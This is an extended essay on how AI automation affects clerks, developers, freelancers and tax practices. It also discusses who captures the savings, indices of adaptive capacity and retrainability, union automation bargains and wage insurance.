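A scheme like this gives the clerk the skill and the permission to use it. The clerk can't automate in secret, though, so any gain depends entirely on what the company does with the saved hours. The article argues for these programs by the value they create for the business. A Harvard Business Review piece that Merchant quotes went further, predicting that employees would increasingly have to automate their own jobs "or get moved out". If every clerk has to do this, the skill no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others.

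### Software developers as a test case

If technical skill protected workers, software developers should be the safest, because they have the skills that most accountants lack and have been automating parts of their own work for decades.

Software developers as a group have done reasonably well so far. *The data does not show mass unemployment*, by the software performance researcher Lemire (2026), shows that the United States had more developers as a share of its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay rose slightly to about $148,000. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that employment in occupations that involve a lot of coding has kept growing, though more slowly, and that job advertisements for developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations.

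Young developers have fared much worse. In payroll records analysed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of developers in their early twenties fell after late 2022, while employment of older developers stayed fairly stable or grew. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that by October 2026 software job listings had risen 15 percent, mostly because of senior and AI-related roles, but young developers' employment had fallen 20 percent. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that new graduates are struggling, particularly in software development, because AI does much of the work.

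Young and experienced developers can both write code, so that skill can't explain why only the young ones lost ground. Experience is the more obvious difference. An experienced developer knows why the company's billing system is built so oddly and which change would break it, much as the wholesaler's senior clerk knows which supplier bills twice.

Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground whether or not their work involved programming. Few customer service representatives can program, yet SIEPR's charts of the payroll data show the same split among them as among developers, with young workers falling behind and older ones holding steady. The overall gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and technology firms.

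Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's. Technical skill might have protected men, who more often do technical work such as software development within the most exposed fifth of occupations. But women also work in more exposed occupations at every age, which could produce the same difference even if coding skills protected no one.

None of this settles whether a clerk who learned to code would be safer, mainly because programming is the developers' job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on a set of software engineering tests in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Developers can automate other work, but they do it with the skill at which AI has improved fastest. If coding loses its value, a clerk who can code still has her knowledge of the accounts, whereas a junior developer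 may have little else to offer yet.

The timing also makes it difficult to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Other possible causes are overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for some of these explanations, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, when AI was good enough to be a plausible cause.

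Companies may also commission far more software as it gets cheaper, while the wholesaler's need for bookkeeping hardly changes with the price. For that reason alone, a clerk who learned to code could have worse prospects than a developer.

### When anyone can describe a program and get one

The clerk in the example wrote her own scripts. She could now ask an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, to write and run them. This removes most of the need to know a programming language, but she still has to say exactly what the scripts should do.

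Suppose a clerk tells an AI agent to write a program that approves any invoice whose price is within 2 percent of the order and whose quantity matches the delivery record. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers, both copies match the order and the delivery, so the program approves both. A clerk who knew that this supplier bills twice would have told the agent to check for duplicates, but someone in the IT department probably would not have thought of it. On this view, plain-language tools make the clerk's expertise more useful for automation, because she needs nothing else to turn what she knows into a working program.

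Al Sweigart, whose book *Automate the Boring Stuff with Python* teaches programming to office workers, told Merchant that readers wrote to say a few small programs had freed up several hours of their days and their colleagues' days. The readers had to learn some Python first, which a clerk with an AI agent can skip.

A non-programmer can still get stuck partway. One web developer told Hasan (*Using the Tool That Replaces You*, 2026) that clients often built 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI and then couldn't get further, and that finishing it took a fairly senior developer. That was in mid-2025, and AI agents are much better now, so more of those clients would presumably finish. But mistakes are less tolerable in accounts than on a website. The best models still get fewer than three-quarters of the items right on Mercor's accounting tests, so a clerk who hands month-end work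 to an agent has to be able to find its mistakes.

She also needs the wholesaler's permission to let an agent read the invoices and post to the ledger. SIEPR reports that finance and accounting are among the most common places for companies to use AI, but that most companies using it limit it to one or two parts of the business or use it only occasionally. In many offices, a clerk who wants to automate her work would therefore have to ask first, which means telling the manager.

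The bigger problem for her is that a lower skill barrier helps everyone else too. If she can get a matching program by asking for one, so can her manager and the colleague at the next desk. Her head start shrinks from the months Gary spent learning to code to perhaps a few days. Her scripts are worth no more to the firm than a substitute would cost, and that cost is falling towards the price of an afternoon's computing.

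### When clients have the same tools

Freelancers should gain more than employees from automating their work, because clients pay them for the finished product rather than for their time. A designer who charges $50 for a logo and makes it in one hour instead of five earns five times as much per hour, provided the price stays at $50.

Between May and August 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who did design, programming, marketing and writing on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. Thirteen did both. Eleven of the sixteen thought it would replace other people, such as beginners, those who didn't keep their skills up to date, or workers in other fields.

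The users got faster, but prices fell. Sajjad Hossain, who used to do graphic design, said his community of freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now doing it for one, two or three. He first blamed inexperienced newcomers who undercut everybody, and then template websites and AI. When Israt Jahan, who does marketing and search engine work, asked clients why they were offering less, they told her they could do the job with AI, and the threat alone was enough to lower the price.

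Hasan calls this the *adoption bind*. Each freelancer adopts AI to stay competitive, but when rivals and clients have it too, the work looks easy and its price falls. The freelance bookkeeper with nineteen small clients could face the same problem. She might use AI to do each client's books in a third of the time and take on twice as many clients, but a café owner might then ask why her $300 monthly fee hasn't dropped.

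Hasan presents the bind as something to test, and the evidence for it is thin. Only three of the thirty participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most were students recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups. Prices on global platforms were also under pressure before AI because workers far outnumber jobs. Hasan cites better evidence that demand fell. On a leading platform, posts for easily automated writing and coding work fell 21 percent relative to posts for manual work in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Freelance coders' technical skill did not prevent this decline.

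### How employers expect to share the gains

German tax practices operate in nearly the opposite kind of market. The government sets the fees for many standard services, and only licensed advisers may prepare certain filings, so a faster adviser doesn't have to charge less. These practices are therefore a good place to see whether employers who can keep the gains from automation expect to share them with their clerks.

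Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed tax advisers from Germany's official register between November 2024 and April 2025, and based their results on 1,736 of them. Most ran small practices (the median had nine employees). The advisers estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations computers could already do. Brüll and colleagues then showed a randomly chosen three-quarters of them a government research institute's figures for some or all of those occupations. The institute puts the share at 100 percent for tax clerks, whose main duties are bookkeeping, payroll and sales-tax returns, and at 62 percent for tax advisers. Almost every adviser had underestimated the share for clerks.

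Advisers who saw the figures for all four occupations raised their estimate for clerks by 13 percentage points on average. As a result, they raised their forecasts of growth in their business's revenue by 1.6 points, profit by 2.6 points and wages by 0.3 points. Their plans to hire and dismiss people did not measurably change, and neither did the number of jobs they later advertised.

By a rough calculation, the staff would get about 8 percent of the additional revenue. The median practice takes in about €1 million a year, so its revenue would rise by €16,000. If its nine employees earn €50,000 each, their combined wages would rise by €1,350, or €150 per person. The 8 percent share is close to the result of a Danish study that Brüll and colleagues cite, which estimated that between 3 and 7 percent of the productivity gains from AI chatbots reached workers' pay.

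These are expectations that the advisers reported minutes after seeing a chart. Fixed pay scales in the profession may also explain part of the small effect on wages. The advisers had already planned to raise wages by about 6 percent, partly because clerks were scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. That shortage probably also explains why learning that software could do all of a clerk's main tasks didn't make employers want to dismiss clerks. Some advisers said clients still arrive with a shoebox of receipts and want to talk to a person. American clerks can't count on the same shortage.

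Even so, practices that used AI regularly planned both to dismiss fewer people and to hire fewer, which resembles the pattern in the American payroll data. Seeing the figures raised the share of advisers who planned to train their staff by about 5 percentage points, from 76 percent. Training may well make a clerk harder to replace, but the owners expected to keep most of the gains from it.

### Why a tool that helps at first can hurt later

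In experiments, AI has often helped weaker workers most. SIEPR describes one in which an AI assistant helped novice and less skilled customer support agents resolve 30 percent more problems an hour, while the best agents gained nothing. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) explain why this advantage for less skilled workers can reverse as the tool improves.

Their model treats a job as two tasks, and each worker has a skill level for each. In its simplest version, a worker's output is the square root of the product of the two skills, so being bad at one task reduces the value of being good at the other. Workers use a tool for a task only if it does the task better than they do.

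Suppose a junior clerk has a skill of 1 at matching invoices and 4 at settling disputes, while a senior clerk has 4 and 9. The junior's output is √(1 × 4) = 2 and the senior's is √(4 × 9) = 6. The table shows what happens when the wholesaler gives both a matching tool that keeps improving.

| Tool's skill at matching | Junior's output | Senior's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2 | 6 | 4 |
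| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first only the junior uses the tool, and the gap in output halves. Once the tool is better at matching than the senior, both use it, and the gap depends on who is better at disputes. Each further improvement in matching then adds more to the senior's output than to the junior's. The senior produces three times as much as the junior without the tool and one and a half times as much in the last two rows. If pay followed output, the tool would therefore leave the junior better off relative to the senior, although the difference in dollars would keep growing.

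Benzell and Myers list ten recent studies of AI tools. Seven found that the tool narrowed the gap between workers, and three found that it widened the gap. Benzell and Myers suggest that most found narrowing because the tools of the time were better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best. If so, those results describe a stage that AI is now moving past in many tasks. Their model holds the workforce fixed, though, so it doesn't cover what happens when a firm decides it needs fewer juniors, even if each one has become more productive.

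The model also fits the clerk who automates her own work, since her scripts in effect give her a very high skill at matching. Suppose she scores 9 at matching with her scripts and 4 at disputes, for an output of 6, while a colleague who can't code scores 1 at matching and 9 at disputes, for an output of 3. The wholesaler then buys a tool that matches invoices as well as her scripts do. Her output stays at 6, and her colleague's rises to √(9 × 9) = 9. A study that measured only the size of the gap between them would find no change, because it is still 3, even though the colleague now produces more than she does.

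If another program then settles disputes better than either clerk, the two produce equal amounts, because their own skill no longer affects the result.

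## Which workers exposed to AI could change jobs, and would retraining help?

If software comes to match invoices and settle disputes better than the wholesaler's clerks do, the clerks' prospects will depend on how easily they can find other work. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the research, points out that exposure scores measure what technology could do, not which workers could cope with losing their jobs.

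### Measuring how well people could cope

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of *adaptive capacity*, a worker's means of coping with a job change, for 300 occupations that employ about 92 percent of US workers. The table shows the index's four components, with findings from the research that Manning and Aguirre used to choose them.

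| Component | How the index measures it | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | People with savings can turn down a bad offer and keep looking |
| Skills | How closely the occupation's skills match those that other occupations need | Workers with more transferable skills lose less pay after a layoff |
| Location | How densely packed jobs are in the areas where the workers live | Swedish workers in sparsely populated areas lost more than those in cities |
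| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44 |

The index measures how many standard deviations an occupation is above or below the average on each component, with the sign reversed for age. It then averages the four numbers and ranks the occupations. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of US workers.

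Suppose an occupation's workers have large savings (+1.0) and live in fairly dense cities (+0.4), but have specialised skills (−0.6) and are older than most workers (−0.8). These scores average zero, which puts the occupation near the middle. Manning and Aguirre weighted the components equally for simplicity, not because the evidence shows that they matter equally.

Exposure here is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model of GPT-4's generation could help someone do in half the time, with tasks that would need extra software counted at half weight. The most exposed quarter of the workforce is 34.7 million people, of whom 23.9 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of all workers covered, combine high exposure with low capacity, and most of them have clerical, administrative or assistant jobs.

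About seven in ten of the most exposed workers seem fairly well placed to cope with losing their jobs, but mostly because they have savings and live near many jobs. In Manning and Aguirre's January 2026 draft, exposure correlated at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people search for longer, but there is little evidence that longer searches lead to better pay. In one study that the draft cites, severance worth two months' earnings lengthened people's searches without raising their later wages. Another found that graduates' pay fell by 20 percent after a layoff, against 3 percent for people who had dropped out of high school. An accountant with a high score might keep up with mortgage payments and still take a large pay cut.

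### Why the vulnerable group shrank from 6.1 million to 3.3 million

The January draft estimated that 6.1 million workers had high exposure to AI and low capacity to change jobs, and news reports and policy briefs may keep quoting that number. The later estimate is 2.8 million lower, probably because several very large occupations were close to the cutoff. Nothing suggests that so many people became better at changing jobs within a year.

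In the draft, an occupation had low capacity if it scored below 25, and ten highly exposed occupations did. General office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents scored between 22 and 24, and they made up 3.8 million of the 6.1 million workers in those ten occupations. Raising the office clerks' score from 22 to 26 would remove 2.5 million workers from the group, leaving 3.6 million.

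The published version covers 300 occupations instead of 356. Because scores are ranks, removing occupations can change the scores of those that remain and which ones fall in the most exposed quarter. The exact count of vulnerable workers is therefore uncertain. The finding that these workers are mostly clerical is more reliable, and it held when Manning and Aguirre tried other ways of building the index.

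Which workers count as exposed also depends on the measure used. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents a new measure, partly calibrated to records of how people use Claude. By this measure, 0.5 percent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 4.7 percent by the paper's benchmark. Exposure is more concentrated in document-heavy legal, financial and analytical work. A retraining scheme based on the new measure would therefore spend more on accountants and less on low-paid workers. But Claude's users are disproportionately well-paid office workers, so the measure may partly reflect who has tried AI so far.

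### Where clerks and accountants fall

Payroll clerks scored 15 for adaptive capacity in the January draft, general office clerks 22 and tax preparers 30. Administrative and office support occupations averaged 36 and were more exposed to AI than any other major group.

Bookkeeping and accounting clerks are not among the ten vulnerable occupations or the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity, which all scored 37 or lower. With 1.5 million workers, the occupation is very unlikely to be missing from the data, so it either fell outside the most exposed quarter or scored at least 37. The wholesaler's clerk probably has somewhat better prospects than someone who only runs payroll, but this is a deduction from the clerks' absence from the lists.

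Accountants rank only moderately among highly exposed occupations, despite their savings. Manning and Aguirre attribute such results to specialised skills or an older workforce. Computer programmers also rank only moderately, while web developers score 97. Being able to write software therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, even though many technical occupations have one.

About 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers in the draft's vulnerable group were women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). The share is probably also high in the smaller group in the published version, since clerical and administrative jobs still dominate it.

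### What the average hides

The index gives every worker in an occupation the same score. One of the wholesaler's clerks might be 31, have a year's pay in the bank and be able to commute to Chicago. Another might be 58, have credit card debt and live in a town where the wholesaler is one of three firms with an accounts department. A scheme that used the scores to decide who gets help would treat them alike. It might also turn away a struggling accountant while helping an office clerk with plenty of savings.

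The skills component has a different weakness, because it depends on what happens to other occupations. It averages an occupation's similarity to every possible destination, with more weight on large and growing ones. Suppose clerks could move to only two occupations of equal size, receptionist (similarity 0.9) and nursing assistant (0.4). Their skills score would be 0.65, and it would fall to 0.57 if half of the receptionist jobs disappeared.

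Manning and Aguirre take their growth rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. If AI shrinks many kinds of office work at once, and faster than projected, clerks will have fewer jobs to move into than the index implies. Displaced workers could also hold down pay in the jobs they enter. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, which has little exposure to AI.

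### What retrained workers earned

The index describes workers' prospects without help. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training improves those prospects, using records from the main federal retraining system. (Hyman also wrote the study of retraining after trade layoffs.) The revised paper covers 1.9 million courses that the system paid for between 2012 and 2024.

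Each trainee is paired with a similar person who went to a job centre but got only job-search help. In the August 2025 draft, both people had to leave the programme in the same year and come from the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure to AI. From those who qualified, the method picked the person closest to the trainee in age, sex, education, location and several other respects. If a former office clerk earns $12,000 a quarter after her course and her match earns $9,000, the estimated return is $3,000 a quarter.

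Trainees from occupations with little exposure to AI earned high returns throughout the period. For trainees from highly exposed occupations, the return rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to about $3,000 in 2022–2024. The later return equals about $12,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the median clerk's pay. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a smaller extent to more training in skills that complement AI.

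Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed records from the same federal system. After training, 16 percent of trainees drove heavy trucks, by far the most common occupation, and about 10 percent were registered or practical nurses.

### The 29 percent penalty

The August 2025 draft drew attention for a different result, that people who retrained for "AI-intensive" work gained 29 percent less. The revised paper's summary doesn't repeat the figure, although its emphasis on moves to less exposed work is consistent with it. The draft's estimates help explain what the penalty meant, with dollar amounts given per quarter in 2010 prices.

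| Trainees | Earnings before training | Gain from training | Gain as a share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| Came from less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aimed for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aimed for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

The 29 percent is the gap between $1,466 and $1,039, but the two groups overlap because many people who came from exposed jobs also aimed for exposed jobs. It makes more sense to compare people by the type of job they aimed for, which gives a gap of 54 percent. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the groups, since people who aimed for exposed work already earned more and had less room to gain.

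"AI-intensive" is also a misleading name for these jobs. The draft applied it to occupations whose tasks a machine could do, according to 2017 ratings, and the ones trainees most often came from included cashier and office clerk. Someone who took a course to become an office clerk would have counted as retraining for AI-intensive work even if they never used AI. The penalty is therefore weak evidence on whether a bookkeeper should learn to work with AI agents.

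### An index that ranks clerks near the bottom

Hyman and colleagues also built a retrainability index to find out when it pays to train for more exposed work. In the draft, an occupation's score depends on where its former workers went. For each destination, the index multiplies the change in exposure, compared with the matched workers, by the gain in pay, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

If paralegals move to work that is half a standard deviation more exposed and their rescaled pay gain is 0.6, the move contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the index. If clerks move to work that is one standard deviation less exposed, the move contributes −0.9 with a rescaled pay gain of 0.9, but only −0.2 with a gain of 0.2. Among people who move to less exposed work, the index therefore gives a lower score to those whose pay rose more.

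In the draft, office and administrative workers ranked 22nd of 23 occupational groups, and only legal, computing, and arts and media workers had positive scores. Former customer service representatives, the most common office workers in the data, often became truck drivers or movers. These moves lowered their exposure to AI and therefore their group's score, so the low rank doesn't mean that training failed them.

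The draft's main example of success was paralegals, some of whom became insurance claims clerks. In Manning and Aguirre's draft, claims clerks are also highly exposed and score only 30 for adaptive capacity, so those paralegals may need to retrain again.

The draft estimated that 25 to 40 percent of occupations were "AI-retrainable", meaning that the average trainee who left them did at least as well as the matched workers in both the change in how exposed their work was and the change in their pay. For occupations that were already highly exposed, the share was only 21 to 23 percent, and it fell to about 10 percent when the draft instead compared trainees with their own earlier jobs and pay. The revised paper still finds that a large share of occupations qualify.

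### Did the training cause the gains?

The trainees were not chosen at random. Caseworkers decided who could take a course, and Hyman and colleagues argue that this made selection partly a matter of chance. But caseworkers may well favour the applicants who seem most motivated, and matching can't account for motivation. In the draft, 30 percent of the trainees from exposed occupations had a job when they enrolled, compared with 20 percent of their matches.

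Before the programme, trainees and the workers they were matched with earned within about $100 a quarter of each other, even though the method did not match them on earnings. People often enrol in training after a temporary drop in pay and would have recovered without it, but the similar earnings make this unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Missing data are a bigger concern. In the draft, only 22 percent of the courses had complete records of trainees' occupations. The main estimates also exclude anyone who had no earnings in at least one quarter, although including people with no earnings hardly changed the results. The estimates cover only the first three quarters after people left the programme, and the gains from retraining after trade layoffs had disappeared by the tenth year. In the federal lottery, access to training money had no measurable effect on earnings.

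Jacobs and Canedy are much less optimistic about the same system. They examined 23 million periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023, and found that only about 5 percent included any training. Among participants with complete enough records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

About three-quarters of trainees earned more in real terms after training, but only 39 percent moved to jobs with less routine office-type work and 29 percent to jobs with less routine manual work. Jacobs and Canedy think much of the rise in pay was recovery from an unusually bad period. Trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants, so even a modest job was an improvement.

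The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Jacobs and Canedy measure how routine a job is, while Hyman and colleagues measure how much of it AI could do. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver moves to a job in which language models could do less of the work, but the new job may be no less routine.

Jacobs and Canedy also score each participant on changes in pay and routine work, and count a positive score as a success. Among people who took registered apprenticeships or courses designed with an employer, 71 percent succeeded, compared with 61 percent of all trainees and 58 percent of people without training. Employers choose their apprentices, so some apprentices would have done well anyway. The success rate fell with age, from 65 percent of participants in their early twenties to 47 percent of those aged 60 to 64.

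### A good time to look for work

The $3,000 return comes from 2022–2024, much of which was an unusually good time to look for a job. In the draft, which covered courses only up to 2023, most of the gains already came from the most recent years, when labour markets were tightest. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more when employers are short of applicants and consider people they would normally reject.

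If they are right, the return to retraining would be smaller when many offices were cutting staff at once, which is when clerks would need it most. The evidence is mixed, since Card and colleagues found signs that training works better in recessions.

The return could also have grown because the people without training did worse. Jacobs and Canedy's success rate, which mostly reflects people who got no training, fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023. If the matched workers' pay stagnated, the gap between them and the trainees would have widened even if the courses had not improved. This can be only part of the explanation, because the draft shows that trainees' own earnings after their courses also rose most in recent years.

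### What has changed since 2024

None of these trainees had to compete with today's AI systems. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that people in the records had lost their jobs for all sorts of reasons, such as a regional office closing. She also warned against generalising to everyone else from trainees who had mostly earned about $40,000 a year.

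As AI improves, learning skills that complement it is riskier than moving to a less exposed job, because AI may take over those skills too. A bookkeeper who learned in 2023 to check AI's transaction coding may find that the software now needs much less checking. Nursing and truck driving were among the less exposed jobs in the data, and progress in software that reads and writes documents has probably changed them less than office work.

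A dismissed clerk therefore faces conflicting evidence about retraining. The injured Danish carpenters did well by building on what they already knew, which for her would mean an accounting degree. But accountants are also highly exposed to AI, and American trainees gained most when they aimed for less exposed work. If she trained as a nurse instead, she could use little of what she knows about ledgers and suppliers. The accounting degree would take three or four years, and nobody knows how much of an accountant's work software will be doing by then.

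## How can the gains from automation reach the workers it displaces?

A clerk who loses her job to automation and retrains bears much of the cost of a change that saved her employer money. The savings may be large enough to cover her losses several times over, but they usually reach her only if workers can block the change or a government steps in.

### Who gets a saving of $1 million?

Suppose a distributor much larger than the plumbing-parts wholesaler buys accounting software that ends the jobs of ten clerks. At the median clerk's pay, their wages total about $507,000 a year. The company also saves on benefits and office space, stops paying some bills twice and collects more discounts for paying early. Altogether it saves $1 million a year before paying the vendor. The table uses invented numbers to show who might get the money.

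| Who gets the money | Only this company has the software | All its rivals have it too | One vendor controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $850,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Customers | $0 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Vendor | $100,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Remaining staff | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The ten clerks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If no rival has the software, the company can leave its prices alone and keep most of the saving. If every rival has it, they undercut one another until customers get most of the saving. A software vendor without competitors can charge nearly as much as the software saves. The remaining staff get 5 percent of the saving, in line with the Danish estimate for AI chatbots, though they could get more if they were hard to replace.

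The clerks get nothing in any of these markets, because nobody who gains has a reason to pay them. US federal law doesn't require severance pay.

If each clerk loses 25 percent of her pay, as the long-serving workers in Pennsylvania did, the ten together lose about $127,000 a year. The winners could cover this loss and still be $873,000 ahead. Economists often call such a change efficient because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Covering the clerks' losses for five years would cost $635,000, less than the software saves in its first year.

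Some automation saves too little to cover the losses of the workers it displaces. Suppose the software is so expensive to run that the company gains only $60,000 a year. The company will still buy it, because it doesn't bear the clerks' $127,000 in losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so technologies."

### Workers who could say no

In the 1950s, longshoremen on the US Pacific coast worked under rules that limited the size of sling loads, set the size of work gangs and sometimes made them handle the same cargo twice. Employers could gain little from machinery while these rules lasted. The longshoremen's union gave up most of them in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which let employers introduce labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year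 for five and a half years into a joint fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

The fund guaranteed longshoremen pay for a set number of hours a week if new methods reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for benefits such as early retirement. The guaranteed payments would shrink in proportion if the fund ran short. If longshoremen broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

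FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history page, puts the industry's savings over the contract at about $200 million, so the fund was worth about 15 percent of the savings. The longshoremen's full share was higher, because they also won wage increases and better pensions.

The agreement gave the same guarantee to "present fully registered" longshoremen, who lifted the cargo, and clerks, who kept the cargo records. Men without full registration and anyone hired later had no claim on the fund.

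*A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2000) describes a similar bargain that New York dockworkers made in 1964. They accepted smaller gangs, and in return employers guaranteed each regular longshoreman 1,600 hours' pay a year, funded by a levy on every ton of cargo. A levy like this raises more money as machines move more cargo, whereas the Pacific fund was a fixed sum. The port had over 35,000 registered longshoremen in 1954 and about 8,000 in 1989, when they moved 50 percent more goods. Some of the early decline came from a drive to give fewer men steadier work.

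New York's newspaper printers had even more power, because their union had a virtual veto over new typesetting equipment. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer in the 1960s, the union asked for half of the wage savings. The publisher refused and gave up the computer, as Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports, so there were no savings to share.

The printers' position had weakened by 1974, when managers at the Daily News produced the paper without them during a slowdown and then locked them out for eighteen days. The contract that followed, with the News and the Times, ran for eleven years. It guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each printer also got six months' paid leave, and those who agreed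 to retire got a $2,500 bonus. The papers could automate as much as they liked, ignore seniority when reassigning people, and let the workforce shrink as printers left. Union members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

The Times set its last issue on the old Linotype machines in July 1978, and within a few years the composing rooms were nearly empty. The union survived only by merging with a larger one. Because the papers could now publish during strikes, the News and the Post could attack their unions two decades later. Freeman calls the security that a generation of printers and longshoremen enjoyed "a magnificent accomplishment", but finds that New York's unions generally failed to protect jobs for the next generation. People who might have become printers in 1980 got nothing, much like the young women who would have become telephone operators.

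Employers paid for these guarantees partly because fighting the unions was expensive. Elevator operators had less to bargain with once passengers could press the buttons themselves. Their union won some termination pay, pensions and retraining but could not slow the loss of jobs, and the number of operators in New York fell by 55 percent between 1950 and 1970. Accounting clerks are closer to the elevator operators, because few office workers in private US firms belong to a union and the wholesaler can install its matching program without its clerks' agreement.

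Workers can also receive their share of the gains as shorter hours. Suppose the distributor's ten clerks came from a department of 40, and the software removed a quarter of the department's work. The company could keep everyone by cutting the week from 40 hours to 30 at the same weekly pay, but it would then save nothing on wages. New York's construction electricians struck in 1962 and won a 25-hour basic week. They still worked at least an hour of overtime a day, and the mayor's appointee found that the agreement created fewer jobs than expected.

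### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance, which tops up pay in a lower-paid new job, helps workers who have no such bargaining power. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance included a permanent wage insurance scheme for workers aged 50 or over. If the new job paid no more than $50,000, the scheme generally paid half the difference between the old and new pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Workers did not have to take a course to qualify. A clerk whose pay fell from $50,670 to $38,000 would have received $6,335 in the first year and reached the $10,000 limit in the second.

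*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. People who lose their jobs just after turning 50 have much the same prospects as those who are slightly younger, but only the older group could fully benefit from the insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working, so the study measured the change at 50 among workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had refused, and subtracted it. The data covered 76,500 workers.

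Eligibility for the subsidy raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned $18,260 more in total, not counting the subsidy. Workers who narrowly missed eligibility had earned $68,630, so the gain was about 27 percent.

About two-thirds of the gain came from eligible workers spending about three months less out of work. Their starting pay was no lower, although they might have been expected to accept worse jobs. Hyman and colleagues suggest that pay held up because wage offers fall the longer people are unemployed, so taking a job early offsets being less choosy. The scheme did not lead more people to change industry, which its early supporters had hoped it would do.

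The scheme seems to have paid for itself. It cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed, and brought the government about $10,800 in lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Slightly more than half of that was savings on unemployment benefits, which trade-displaced workers could draw for up to three years. Most states stop paying other workers after 26 weeks, so a scheme for clerks would save less on benefits, but the extra tax revenue alone would have covered the cost of this scheme.

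A national scheme might work less well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for the American scheme, too few to affect anyone else's job search. If every displaced worker qualified, employers might offer lower wages, knowing the government would top them up, and subsidised workers might take jobs that others would have got. Smaller schemes in Canada and Germany had modest or unclear effects, perhaps because their rules were stricter. Canada's required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, but more than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that.

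The payments also replace only a small part of the lost earnings. A clerk who earns $12,670 less a year for ten years loses about $127,000 and gets back at most $10,000. Taxpayers fund the payments, so the company that bought the software keeps its savings.

### Steering firms towards different tools

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want firms to use tools that make workers' expertise more useful instead of less necessary. One of their examples is an assistant from the equipment maker Schneider Electric that compares pictures of faulty machinery with past cases and suggests repairs. Engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time, and they still decide what to do.

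A wholesaler might choose between two programs for disputed invoices. One settles the disputes itself, so the company no longer needs a clerk who knows which supplier bills twice. The other collects the emails and delivery records and leaves the decision to the clerk, who may then have time for new work, such as negotiating payment terms. Acemoglu and colleagues think only technologies that create new tasks clearly benefit workers. A tool that lets beginners do an expert's job helps the beginners but exposes the expert to competition.

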